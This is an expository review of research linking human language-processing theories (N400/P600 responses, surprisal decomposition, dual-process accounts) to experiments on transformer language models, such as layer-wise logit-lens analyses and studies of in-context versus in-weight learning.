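The estimated response is 0 if a layer's vector keeps the same direction, and it grows as the direction changes. The network knew only 16 words, and its designers built the separation between the two steps into it. The network shows that the theory can work as a mechanism, but not that the brain uses that mechanism.

An experiment by Delogu and colleagues supports the theory using sentences that don't reverse who does what. People read, in German, "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu." "Restaurant" makes "menu" easy to retrieve, but John should no longer have a menu to open. "Menu" produced a larger P600 here than in a version where John entered the restaurant, with no difference in the N400.

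When John entered an apartment instead, "menu" should have been hard both to retrieve and to integrate, but only the N400 effect appeared. Aurnhammer, Crocker and Brouwer (2023), in *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension*, attribute this to overlap between the responses. The N400 is a negative voltage and the P600 is a positive one, so they partly cancel when they occur at the same time, and a large N400 can hide a P600. In a follow-up study, the comparison sentence was equally unrelated to menus, and the N400 effect disappeared while the P600 effect returned. This is good evidence for overlap in that case, but overlap could be used to explain almost any missing P600, so each case needs a similar check.

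### An associative reading beside the grammatical one

Other researchers, including Kim and Osterhout, Kuperberg, and Michalon and Baggio, propose that people process a sentence in two or more streams. A semantic stream quickly assembles the most plausible meaning from the words and largely ignores the grammar, while another stream follows the grammar. For the javelin sentence, the semantic stream produces the reading that the athletes threw the javelin, which is plausible, so the N400 doesn't increase. The grammatical stream produces the reading that the javelin threw the athletes, and the conflict between the two readings causes the P600.

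The best evidence for this view comes from two sentence openings that Kim and Osterhout (2005) tested, "The hearty meal was devouring" and "The dusty tabletop was devouring". Both make an object devour something, but people devour meals, not tabletops. The meal sentence produced a larger P600, and the tabletop sentence a larger N400. Multi-stream accounts predict this difference because the semantic stream can produce a plausible reading of the first sentence, that the meal was devoured, which conflicts with the grammar. The tabletop sentence has no such reading, so semantic processing is difficult immediately, and both streams yield nonsense.

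Retrieval-integration theory can explain the N400 result, since "meal" helps a reader retrieve "devouring" and "tabletop" doesn't. But the tabletop sentence should also be hard to integrate, so the theory can again explain the lack of a P600 effect only through overlap.

Multi-stream accounts have the opposite problem with "the javelin has the athletes summarised". No plausible event connects these words, so the streams should agree and only the N400 should increase. Hoeks and colleagues found that both the N400 and the P600 increased.

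The two theories resemble different findings about language models. Retrieval-integration theory describes a chain, like going from "hot" to "froid" through "cold". A semantic stream is more like Claude's direct link from Dallas to "Austin". Claude also used the path through Texas, so evidence for either a chain or a shortcut in people wouldn't rule out the other.

### Both responses to the same word

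Aurnhammer and colleagues looked for a prediction on which the theories differ. They reanalysed recordings of people reading German sentences such as "Yesterday sharpened the lumberjack the axe" and "Yesterday ate the lumberjack the axe". On average, "axe" produced a larger N400 and a larger P600 after "ate" than after "sharpened". Multi-stream accounts could explain this if only the N400 increased on some readings of a sentence and only the P600 on others. Retrieval-integration theory predicts that both increase on the same reading, because a context that makes a word hard to retrieve generally makes it hard to integrate too.

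The data covered 2,027 trials from 40 people. EEG voltages drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the word, which pushes the N400 and P600 time windows in the same direction, so the researchers controlled for each trial's average voltage over the 1,200 milliseconds after the word appeared. With this correction, the voltages in the two windows had a correlation of −0.49, meaning that larger N400s went with larger P600s. Without it, the correlation was 0.67, so a more negative N400 went with a more negative voltage in the P600 window, which had seemed to favour the multi-stream view. A regression that let the size of the correction vary over time also found that larger N400s went with larger P600s, as did separate analyses of each condition and of the restaurant sentences.

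The correction itself could produce some of this negative correlation, because it holds the average voltage over the 1,200 milliseconds constant. If two numbers must average 5 and one is 7, the other has to be 3. The N400 and P600 windows together make up half of the 1,200 milliseconds, so the correction forces a similar trade-off between them. The P600 voltage alone correlated at 0.94 with the average.

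Aurnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that their regression can't measure how much of the pattern comes from noise shared between the windows. As a check, they showed that N400 voltages help reproduce the average P600 difference between the "ate" and "sharpened" sentences. But those sentences already differ in both responses, so a negative relationship from any source would move the estimate toward the observed difference. A better check would be to run the same analysis on EEG recorded when no word appears. If the correlation is much weaker there, the coupling is probably real.

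Even if the coupling is real, it would be evidence only against versions of the multi-stream view in which a word triggers one response or the other. A version with graded responses could allow a word to trigger both.

### Dividing surprisal in two

Li and Futrell (2024) propose such a version in *Decomposition of surprisal*. A word's surprisal is −log P(word | context), so less probable words have higher surprisal. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/128 has 7 bits. Earlier work used surprisal to measure the total effort a word requires. Li and Futrell divide that effort into a quick, shallow reading of the word and the further work needed to read it accurately.

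The reader's interpretation w of a printed word x, in context c, follows the distribution

p(w | c, x) ∝ p₀(w | c) · exp(−λ d(w, x))

Here p₀ is what the reader expected before seeing the word, and d measures how different w and x are in spelling and meaning. The number λ sets how closely the reader looks. At λ = 0 the reader goes entirely by expectation, and at very large values the reader sees exactly what is on the page. A moderate value gives the shallow reading, p_λ. The two parts of surprisal are

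shallow = KL(p_λ ‖ p₀)

deep = −log p₀(x | c) − shallow

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the reader has moved from the original expectation. Li and Futrell propose that the size of the N400 is proportional to the shallow part and the size of the P600 to the deep part.

One of their examples is "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". Suppose a reader expects "anecdote" with a probability of 1/2 and "antidote" with a probability of 1/128, so that "antidote" carries 7 bits of surprisal. If the reader at first takes the word to be "anecdote", the shallow part is only 1 bit and the deep part is the other 6. If the sentence instead ends in "hearse", also with a probability of 1/128, no expected word looks like it, so the reader sees "hearse" from the start and all 7 bits are shallow. People's responses follow this pattern. "Hearse" produces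 an N400 effect, while "antidote" produces a smaller N400 effect and a P600 effect.

To simulate such experiments, Li and Futrell used GPT-2 for the expectations and a larger language model to suggest possible misreadings. Their model reproduced the responses to "The student is going to the library to borrow a hook", where "hook" resembles the expected "book" and increases both the N400 and the P600. It also reproduced the difference between the responses to the meal and tabletop sentences, because sentences like the one about the meal more often have a plausible alternative, such as "devoured" for "devouring".

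The results depend on which misreadings the larger model generates. The simulated P600 was too small for "The victims reported robbery markets", which has errors of both grammar and meaning. The larger model had generated readings such as "robbery masterminds", but the simulation required "robbery to markets".

Explaining the javelin sentence requires a different kind of misreading, because "thrown" is already the expected word and the mistake is about who threw what. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022) divides surprisal in a similar way, but allows the reader to misinterpret the context. The N400 then reflects how surprising the word is under the misinterpretation, and the P600 reflects the effort of correcting the misinterpretation. The paper describes this as a model of what the brain computes and leaves open how the brain computes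 it.

### Predicting brain responses with language models

Researchers can also test whether a language model's surprisal predicts how people respond to ordinary text. *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences* (De Varda, Marelli and Amenta, 2023) compared several measures of word predictability, using existing EEG and reading-time data. One human measure was cloze probability, the share of people who guess a word when asked what comes next. Another was people's rating, from 1 to 5, of how much they expected the word. Other measures came from seven transformers in the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, and from simpler models, including counts of two- to four-word sequences, a probabilistic grammar and a recurrent network.

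All of these measures predicted the N400, and the ratings predicted it best. Only the ratings, the logarithm of cloze probability and the transformers predicted the P600. De Varda and colleagues consider this consistent with the view that the P600 reflects complex integration, because the simpler models use less of the context or use it less well.

However, the P600 result was the opposite of what retrieval-integration theory and Li and Futrell's model predict, which is that unexpected words generally have a more positive P600. The ratings had a positive coefficient for both responses, 0.31 for the N400 and 0.18 for the P600, so more predictable words had a less negative N400, as expected, but also a more positive P600.

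Overlap may explain this too. If the N400 lasts into the P600 window, unexpected words will also have more negative voltages there. The shallow measures might then fail to predict the P600 because the N400 has mostly faded by then, rather than because the P600 reflects a deeper process. The contrast between shallow and sophisticated measures is therefore weaker evidence for two stages than it first appears.

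Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, compared two networks with similar designs, trained on the same texts. One learned to predict the next word, and the other learned to predict the whole event, including who did what to whom, from the words so far. The surprisal from the first network and the changes in the internal representation of the second each predicted the N400, even after the researchers accounted for the other. The N400 therefore also seems to track changes in the meaning of the whole sentence, which makes it harder to explain by retrieval alone.

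Lopopolo and Rabovsky point out that surprisal measures a model's output and doesn't directly reveal the processes inside it. For example, the word-sequence counts in de Varda and colleagues' study predict the N400, but this doesn't show that readers understand sentences by counting four-word sequences.

The EEG measures have a similar limit. The size of an N400 is a single number, which may reflect how hard a word was to retrieve but not what the reader retrieved. It therefore can't even show that an intermediate value is represented, which is the first of the three tests for one. The equivalent of replacing Texas with California would be to change the word meaning a reader has retrieved and check whether the interpretation changes to match, which nobody can do with EEG.

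### Does a language model have a separate semantic stream?

The linguist Ray Jackendoff and the cognitive scientist Giosuè Baggio have developed versions of the parallel architecture, a theory in which syntax and semantics are separate systems that can each combine words and that exchange information selectively. A transformer has no such division, since the same vectors hold information about grammar and meaning. *Neural Generative Models and the Parallel Architecture of Language* (Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3 nonetheless behaves as the theory would predict, using questions about sentences whose grammar and meaning don't match.

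Some of the sentences resembled the one about the hearty meal, such as "The murder had been witnessing by the three bystanders". When asked for the agent, the one who performs the action, GPT-3 chose the later noun phrase (here "the three bystanders") 70% of the time, or 82% when the prompt included two worked examples. When asked for the grammatical subject, it was right 79% of the time without examples and every time with them. The model could therefore identify the grammatical subject and still choose the more plausible agent.

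The word "by" is a grammatical clue that the bystanders are the agent, so this may not be a case of meaning overriding grammar. GPT-3 may have treated "witnessing" as a mistake for "witnessed". Sentences like the one about the javelin would be a better test, because their grammar is normal and supports only the absurd reading.

Other results suggest that GPT-3 relied heavily on common associations. It could often supply a missing verb, such as "playing" in "The pianist begins the symphony". With examples in the prompt, it gave people's most common answer 69% of the time. But it also completed "The publisher began the novel" with "writing", which suits the novel but not the publisher. Given "The student will hear the lecture, and the nanny will the baby", it answered that the nanny will hear the lecture rather than the baby.

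GPT-3 also recovered the original event from scrambled sentences 70% of the time with examples in the prompt, and 42% of the time without them. Like people, it became less accurate as the researchers swapped more words.

Rambelli and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's behaviour partly agrees with the parallel architecture, although its design doesn't include an independent semantic system. Researchers could look for two readings inside a model using the methods that Oh and colleagues applied to idioms. If a model represents both "the athletes threw the javelin" and "the javelin threw the athletes", they could suppress one reading and see whether the other determines the answer. If it did, that would be evidence of two competing interpretations, though not necessarily of two separate systems.

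### Words and rules

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about whether people use one system or two to form words. According to the words-and-rules theory, which Steven Pinker has defended, people retrieve irregular past tenses such as "went" from memory and form regular ones such as "walked" with a rule that adds "-ed". In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned both kinds with a single set of connections and no explicit rules. Critics replied that the network made errors people don't make and didn't apply the regular ending to new verbs as freely as people do.

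A person or a model can also form new words by analogy, treating a new word like the familiar words it resembles. For regular patterns, rules and analogies usually give the same answer. Both would turn an invented adjective "blickable" into the noun "blickability", since almost every familiar adjective ending in "-able" works this way. Less regular patterns are better for telling the two apart. "Curious" becomes "curiosity" and "generous" becomes "generosity", but "nervous" usually becomes "nervousness". If the choice for an invented adjective in "-ous" depends on which of these words it most resembles, that favours analogy over a general rule for the ending.

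*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models generalize by analogy in derivational morphology, the formation of new words from existing ones, as when "curious" becomes "curiosity". One possible mechanism is a linear associative memory. Overlap between keys can make such a memory return the wrong fact, but it could also help a model choose a suitable ending for a new word by blending the endings of similar words.

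If models do generalise by analogy, success on new items is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. A model could form "blickability" by drawing on many stored pairs at once, without separating the word from its ending. Tang and colleagues studied a small transformer that rearranged colours according to arbitrary definitions in the prompt, and analogy with familiar words is less likely to explain this behaviour. Models may therefore use analogy for some kinds of generalisation and more rule-like procedures for others.

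### Models that remember more than readers

Language models that stand in for readers should at least predict what readers expect. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that newer models do this less well because they remember too much. In earlier studies, models that predicted the next word more accurately also explained reading times better. From about 2022, studies of more powerful models found the reverse.

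One reason is long-term memory. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace will assign a high probability to "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers won't expect it. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise a passage after training on it only a few times. In one analysis of reading times, models predicted proper names much better than people did, and the mismatch was greater in larger models.

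Models also have a much better short-term memory than people for the text they are reading. A transformer can attend to a word thousands of words earlier as easily as to a recent one, and induction heads can copy what followed that earlier word. When a long passage is repeated, models predict the second copy almost perfectly, but people don't. People also struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", where they have to remember three possible subjects. A model's surprisal doesn't predict how much they slow down at "ate".

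Limiting a language model's memory can help it predict human reading times. Models trained on less text often do better, as do some that give more weight to recent words or can access only a few of them. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts that don't vary the demands on memory in a controlled way. They suggest asking readers which facts they know and comparing the answers with their reading times, and testing how well readers remember lists or characters' names after different amounts of text.

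The best model may also depend on which human response researchers want to predict. In de Varda and colleagues' data, the smallest GPT-2 model was among the best predictors of several eye-movement measures, but the two largest GPT-Neo models were among the best predictors of the P600. A larger model's extra knowledge could make it worse at predicting how long people look at a word but still help it predict later responses. However, the P600 result went in an unexpected direction, so it is unclear what those later responses reflect.

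## Dual-process theories and two ways of learning

A whale looks like a fish and lives in the sea, so someone asked to classify it may think "fish" before answering "mammal". Dual-process theories explain such conflicts by proposing that people have two ways of reaching an answer. In 1996, the psychologist Steven Sloman called one associative, because it relies on similarity and on which things tend to occur together. He called the other rule-based, because it operates on symbols with a logical structure. In his account, the two can give different answers to the same problem at once, and the rule-based process can suppress the associative one but not switch it off completely.

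Jonathan Evans reviewed dual-process theories in 2008. They all contrasted fast, automatic and unconscious processes with slow, deliberate and conscious ones, but Evans concluded that these features don't divide neatly between two systems. In some theories, the two processes run in parallel and compete, while in others the fast process runs first and shapes what the slow one considers.

Associative and rule-based processes are two routes to the same judgement and can disagree, whereas retrieval and integration are two steps that a reader needs for every word. The multi-stream view of comprehension is a closer parallel to dual-process theories, because in that view a plausible reading competes with the grammatical one.

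Critics reply that a single system could produce both patterns. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) explain in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* that, in research on how people learn categories, single-system theorists argue that similarity and selective attention account for most findings. For example, a whale will seem similar to a fish if a person attends to its shape, but to a cow if they attend to how it feeds its young. Defenders of two systems point to double dissociations, where a change in conditions improves performance on one kind of task and worsens it on another.

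### A tempting answer inside the model

Asked for the capital of Illinois, people may think of Chicago before Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested whether language models also favour the tempting answer before the right one. They applied the logit lens at each layer l and compared the two answers:

Δ(l) = log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago)

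This is negative where Chicago is ahead. If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer and L is the last layer, their measure of a *change of mind* is

min(0, Δ(L)) − m if m is negative, and 0 otherwise.

The other measure, *time to decision*, is the first layer from which the right answer stays ahead, or the last layer if it never gets ahead. In a four-layer model with values of −1, −3, −1 and 2, the change of mind is 3 and the time to decision is layer 4. If the last value were −2, the change of mind would be 1, because Chicago would still be ahead.

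They tested 18 language models, with between 124 million and 405 billion weights, on questions with and without a tempting wrong answer:

| Task | Tempting wrong answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals (recalled, or chosen from two options) | Chicago for Illinois | Marseille for France |
| Animal categories | A whale is a fish | A salmon is a mammal |
| Gender | A carpenter who is a grandmother is a man | A carpenter who is a grandfather is a woman |
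| Logical arguments | "Invalid" for a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | A wrong verdict that beliefs do not favour |

Models generally settled on an answer in later layers when a question had a tempting wrong answer. Their leading answer also changed more between layers on questions about capitals and animals, but not on those about gender or logical arguments. The missing effect for logical arguments matters because a conflict between logic and belief is a standard case for dual-process theories. Settling later is weaker evidence than changing answers that a model resolves a conflict, because the measure of settling time gives the latest possible value to every question the model gets wrong.

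The pattern also depends on the model. For capitals, OLMo 2 13B favored the large city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. GPT-2, the smallest model, favored the large city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favored the capital throughout. Mid-sized models tended to show larger shifts between answers across layers even on questions without a tempting wrong answer, so the measure must partly reflect something other than the effect of such an answer.

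A single process could make a model's leading answer change between layers. Chughtai and colleagues found that models add up separate cues when they recall a fact. If cues that favour well-known cities in Illinois arrive in earlier layers than cues that favour capitals, Chicago will lead at first and Springfield will overtake it. The intermediate readings could also favour Chicago because it is a common word. Hu and colleagues got similar results with the tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens. Their results make a fault in the lens less likely, but don't rule out an early preference for common names.

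### Predicting people's accuracy and response times

Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. For the capitals, they collected typed answers from 56 people and choices between two options from 41. For animals, they used an earlier study that tracked how 108 people moved a computer mouse towards an answer. They also tested people and two vision transformers on recognising objects in distorted images.

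A model's final output already predicts some of what people find difficult. To test whether change across the layers improves the prediction, the researchers began with a regression based on measures from the last layer, such as the probability of the right answer and the model's overall uncertainty. They then added measures of change across the layers, one at a time. Many of these improved the prediction of people's accuracy, response times and other signs of effort, such as use of the backspace key. The same was true when the original regression used a middle layer instead.

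Some of the measures explained a substantial share of the differences between questions, but many combinations of model, measure and human response explained almost none. In the language tasks, on average, a model's confidence in the right answer predicted people's accuracy better than it predicted their response times and other signs of effort, while its uncertainty predicted those signs better than it predicted accuracy. With images, uncertainty predicted accuracy better than it predicted response time.

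Larger models tended to predict people better on logical arguments and when people chose between two cities. On animals they predicted people worse.

These results suggest that similar questions are difficult for models and people, and that a model's final output only partly reflects this similarity. They are weaker evidence that the difficulty has the same cause. The human data on capitals covered only the 42 questions with a tempting city, so they can't show whether temptation itself slowed people down.

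### Blocked and interleaved practice

Some of the best evidence for two systems comes from how the order of examples affects learning. In one study that Russin and colleagues build on, people learned to sort items into two categories. When a simple rule such as "short lines are in A" separated the categories, people learned better with *blocked* practice, where all the items from one category came before any from the other. When the category depended on two features together, such as length and angle, they learned better with *interleaved* practice, which mixed the categories. The differences were 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations, respectively. A dual-process account explains this with one system that tests explicit rules and another that adjusts gradually.

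Russin and colleagues tried to reproduce both effects in a single transformer. A transformer can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (in-context learning) or by adjusting its weights after errors, which they call *in-weight learning*. Their 64 items combined two features with eight possible values each. The network learned from 32 items and had to classify the rest.

A network that started untrained could learn only through its weights, and it did better with interleaved practice on both kinds of category. With blocked practice, learning category B overwrote what it had learned about category A, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

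Another network then practiced on 12,000 different sorting tasks and learned to find a rule from examples in the prompt. With its weights frozen, this network could solve new tasks that had a simple rule, and it did better when the examples were blocked. It struggled when the category depended on both features. Once its weights could change again, it showed both human patterns. In-context learning succeeded on tasks with a simple rule, leaving few errors to correct. It failed on the other tasks, so the errors changed the weights, and interleaving helped.

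The same division appeared in a task that requires composition. The network saw coloured animals and had to give each one's position on a grid, where the colour set one coordinate and the animal set the other. If blue means x = 3 and an alligator means y = 2, a blue alligator belongs at (3, 2). There were five colours and five animals, and the examples covered one row and one column, or 9 of the 25 combinations. In the original human study, 47 of 58 people could place the other 16 after blocked practice, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. The untrained network learned the nine examples but failed on new combinations. The network that had practised on related tasks placed the new combinations almost perfectly after blocked examples.

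This supports the single-system reply, because one set of weights produced a dissociation that seemed to need two systems. But all 12,000 practice tasks had simple rules and blocked examples, and the researchers confirmed that this is why the network preferred blocked examples. The experiment therefore shows that one network can have both preferences, but it doesn't explain why people have them. Two ordinary language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are more informative on this point because they had no special training. They placed new coloured animals well, did better with blocked examples, and did badly when the researchers rotated the grid so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates.

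The distinction between in-weight and in-context learning doesn't match the one between stored association and composition. A model that gets from "hot" to "froid" through "cold" learned both steps in its weights. The small transformer that Wang, Yue and colleagues trained on invented facts also learned to combine stored facts, though only after very long training. In-weight learning failed to generalise on the animal grid, but that result is much narrower because it comes from training on a single small task.

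### Why easy learning can leave less behind

People who can keep the relevant information in working memory learn faster but remember less later. Russin and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of the errors. In standard training, the error signal for the score of the right answer is

p − 1

where p is the probability that the network gave that answer. If the examples in the prompt let it answer with a probability of 0.99, the signal is −0.01 and the weights hardly change. If p is only 0.5, the signal is 50 times larger.

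To test this, they randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples to simulate a heavier load on working memory. The network then generalised less well, learned more slowly and made more errors. But when they later removed all the examples from the prompt, it remembered the items better than a network that had learned with full access to the examples. Human studies had found the same combination of slower learning and better memory under a heavier load. EEG recordings in those studies also showed smaller responses to errors when people could rely on working memory.

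The network result follows partly from the setup, since a network that can't access its examples has to use its weights. The EEG evidence is more helpful because it supports the proposed link in people between smaller errors and weaker memory.

### When people memorise and when they find the rule

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, studied what makes a learner choose memory or inference. In their experiments, with 530 people in total, each screen showed a ring of seven pictures and seven digits around a central picture. During training, the ring included a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. The researchers did not reveal this rule. People could either work it out or memorise the digit for each picture.

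What varied was how often pictures came back. The probability of the kth most common picture was proportional to

1 / k^α

At α = 0, all 150 training trials had different pictures. At α = 4, one picture appeared in 139 of them. After training, one test used new pictures, where only the rule could help, and another used familiar pictures that did not appear in the ring, where only memory could help. Chance accuracy was 10%.

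| Training | New pictures | Familiar pictures missing from the ring |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures different (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| One picture dominates (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Small transformers trained on a version of the task followed the same pattern, and the switch came at around α = 1 in both people and networks. When the ring contradicted what people had memorised, they again relied on the strategy their training had favoured.

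The results at the extremes are less impressive than the table suggests. At α = 0 no picture repeated, so there was little to memorise. At α = 4 the memory test used pictures in the same proportions as training, so knowing the digit for one picture was enough to answer most of the test. Mixed training gives better evidence that memory and inference can coexist. When half the trials came from an even distribution and half from a skewed one, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both strategies.

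The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first did better on the rule than people who saw repeated pictures first, and they remembered the repeated pictures equally well. The transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. Another possible reason is that these networks started with no experience, while people have years of practice at finding rules. The network that Russin and colleagues first trained on thousands of related tasks did show human-like order effects, though on different tasks from these.

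To see how people applied the rule, the researchers blurred the screen and let participants reveal one small area at a time with the mouse. People who had learned the rule usually looked for the picture that matched the central one, then moved to its digit. The transformer used an induction head, which performs the same two operations in the opposite order. It attached every picture to its digit before looking for the match, while people seemed to link a digit only to the picture they needed. The researchers caution that these similarities don't mean people and transformers use the same algorithm.

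### Does knowledge sit below reasoning?

Another line of work maps the two processes onto a model's layers. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, gave 15 models multiple-choice questions in two ways. For "fast thinking", the model had to answer with a single letter. For "slow thinking", it wrote out its reasoning before answering. They treat accuracy on the fast answers as a measure of knowledge and the change in accuracy as a measure of reasoning:

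gain from reasoning = accuracy(slow) − accuracy(fast) = errors corrected − right answers spoiled

Phi 4, for example, got 78.1% of the MMLU exam questions right when it answered fast. Reasoning corrected its answers to 10.2% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 4.2%, which raised its score to 84.1%. Averaged over the models, reasoning raised scores by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics but lowered them by 3.0 in political science. Small models changed more right answers to wrong ones. The Llama model with 1 billion weights did this to 52.6% of its correct fast answers, compared with 7.2% for the one with 70 billion.

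These figures measure the effect of writing, but a fast answer doesn't depend on knowledge alone, because models can also combine steps within one forward pass. Yang and colleagues also describe slow thinking as an adjustment to a fast answer, yet their prompt doesn't ask the model for a fast answer first.

Yang and colleagues compared each layer's activity during fast and slow thinking in two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment. Activity stayed similar in the lower layers but diverged in the higher ones. They concluded from these two models that knowledge retrieval takes place mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones.

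The measurements fit simpler explanations. Lower layers may look alike because both prompts contain the same question, regardless of what those layers do with it. Higher layers prepare the next token, which is a single letter for one prompt and the start of an explanation for the other. A prompt asking for a letter and one asking for a long description that requires no reasoning might therefore produce a similar divergence.

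Removing layers is a stronger test because it shows what a task depends on. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that removing the most critical layers from versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B cut mathematics scores by 60% to 80%, while removing a layer cut trivia scores by at most 10% to 30%. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that school mathematics problems depended heavily on middle and deep layers.

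These results are consistent with part of the claim, but the tasks also differ in length. If removing a layer left each token with a 99% chance of being acceptable, a two-token trivia answer would have no unacceptable tokens about 98% of the time, but a 100-token solution to a mathematics problem would have none only about 37% of the time. Accuracy could therefore fall more on mathematics than on trivia even if the layer had no special role in reasoning.

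*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied mainly Qwen3, found the strongest signs of composition in the middle layers rather than the top ones. The outer layers mostly preserved and passed on information from the input. Knowledge isn't confined to lower layers either, since the edit by Merullo and colleagues to later layers of OLMo reduced its recall of trivia.

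In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the two as ends of a continuum defined by how much a model has to transform the information it retrieves. They point out that fast and slow prompts alter the process that researchers want to observe. In part of their study, they used the same two prompt templates for every set of questions to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording. A similar control would make the comparison by Yang and colleagues much easier to interpret.

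### Effort and deliberation

Within one forward pass, the best-supported counterpart to dual-process theory is that models use both direct associations and intermediate results. Claude, for example, uses both to get from Dallas to Austin, and its two-step answers depend on the J-space far more than its continuations of ordinary text do. The questions about capitals provide a partial counterpart to competition between answers. Neither counterpart requires two separate systems, because all these computations share the same layers and residual stream.

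Effort has no clear counterpart in an ordinary transformer, which runs every layer even when the question is easy. Some systems stop at an earlier layer when the answer already looks certain, and in those systems an earlier decision would mean a faster answer.

A model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on a harder problem, since every token it writes requires another forward pass. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, wrote an average of 1,050 tokens for questions it got right and 1,538 for those it got wrong. Writing also lets a model revise its initial answer. When the researchers added a hint to mathematics questions that pointed to a wrong answer, the fast score of a model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 39% to 8%. Its slow score fell from 62% to 40%, so reasoning only partly offset the hint's effect.

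*From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, compares basic language models to fast, intuitive thought and reasoning models to slow, analytical thought. The comparison fits differences in effort and deliberation better than the difference between association and rules, because basic models can also combine intermediate results without writing them down. Written reasoning isn't a separate system either, since the same weights produce every token, by association, composition or both. It also doesn't always show how the model reached its answer, as in Claude's account of carrying the 1. A more direct test would be to ask a model for the capital of Illinois with and without written reasoning, and check whether "Chicago" still ranks first in the middle layers just before the model writes "Springfield".
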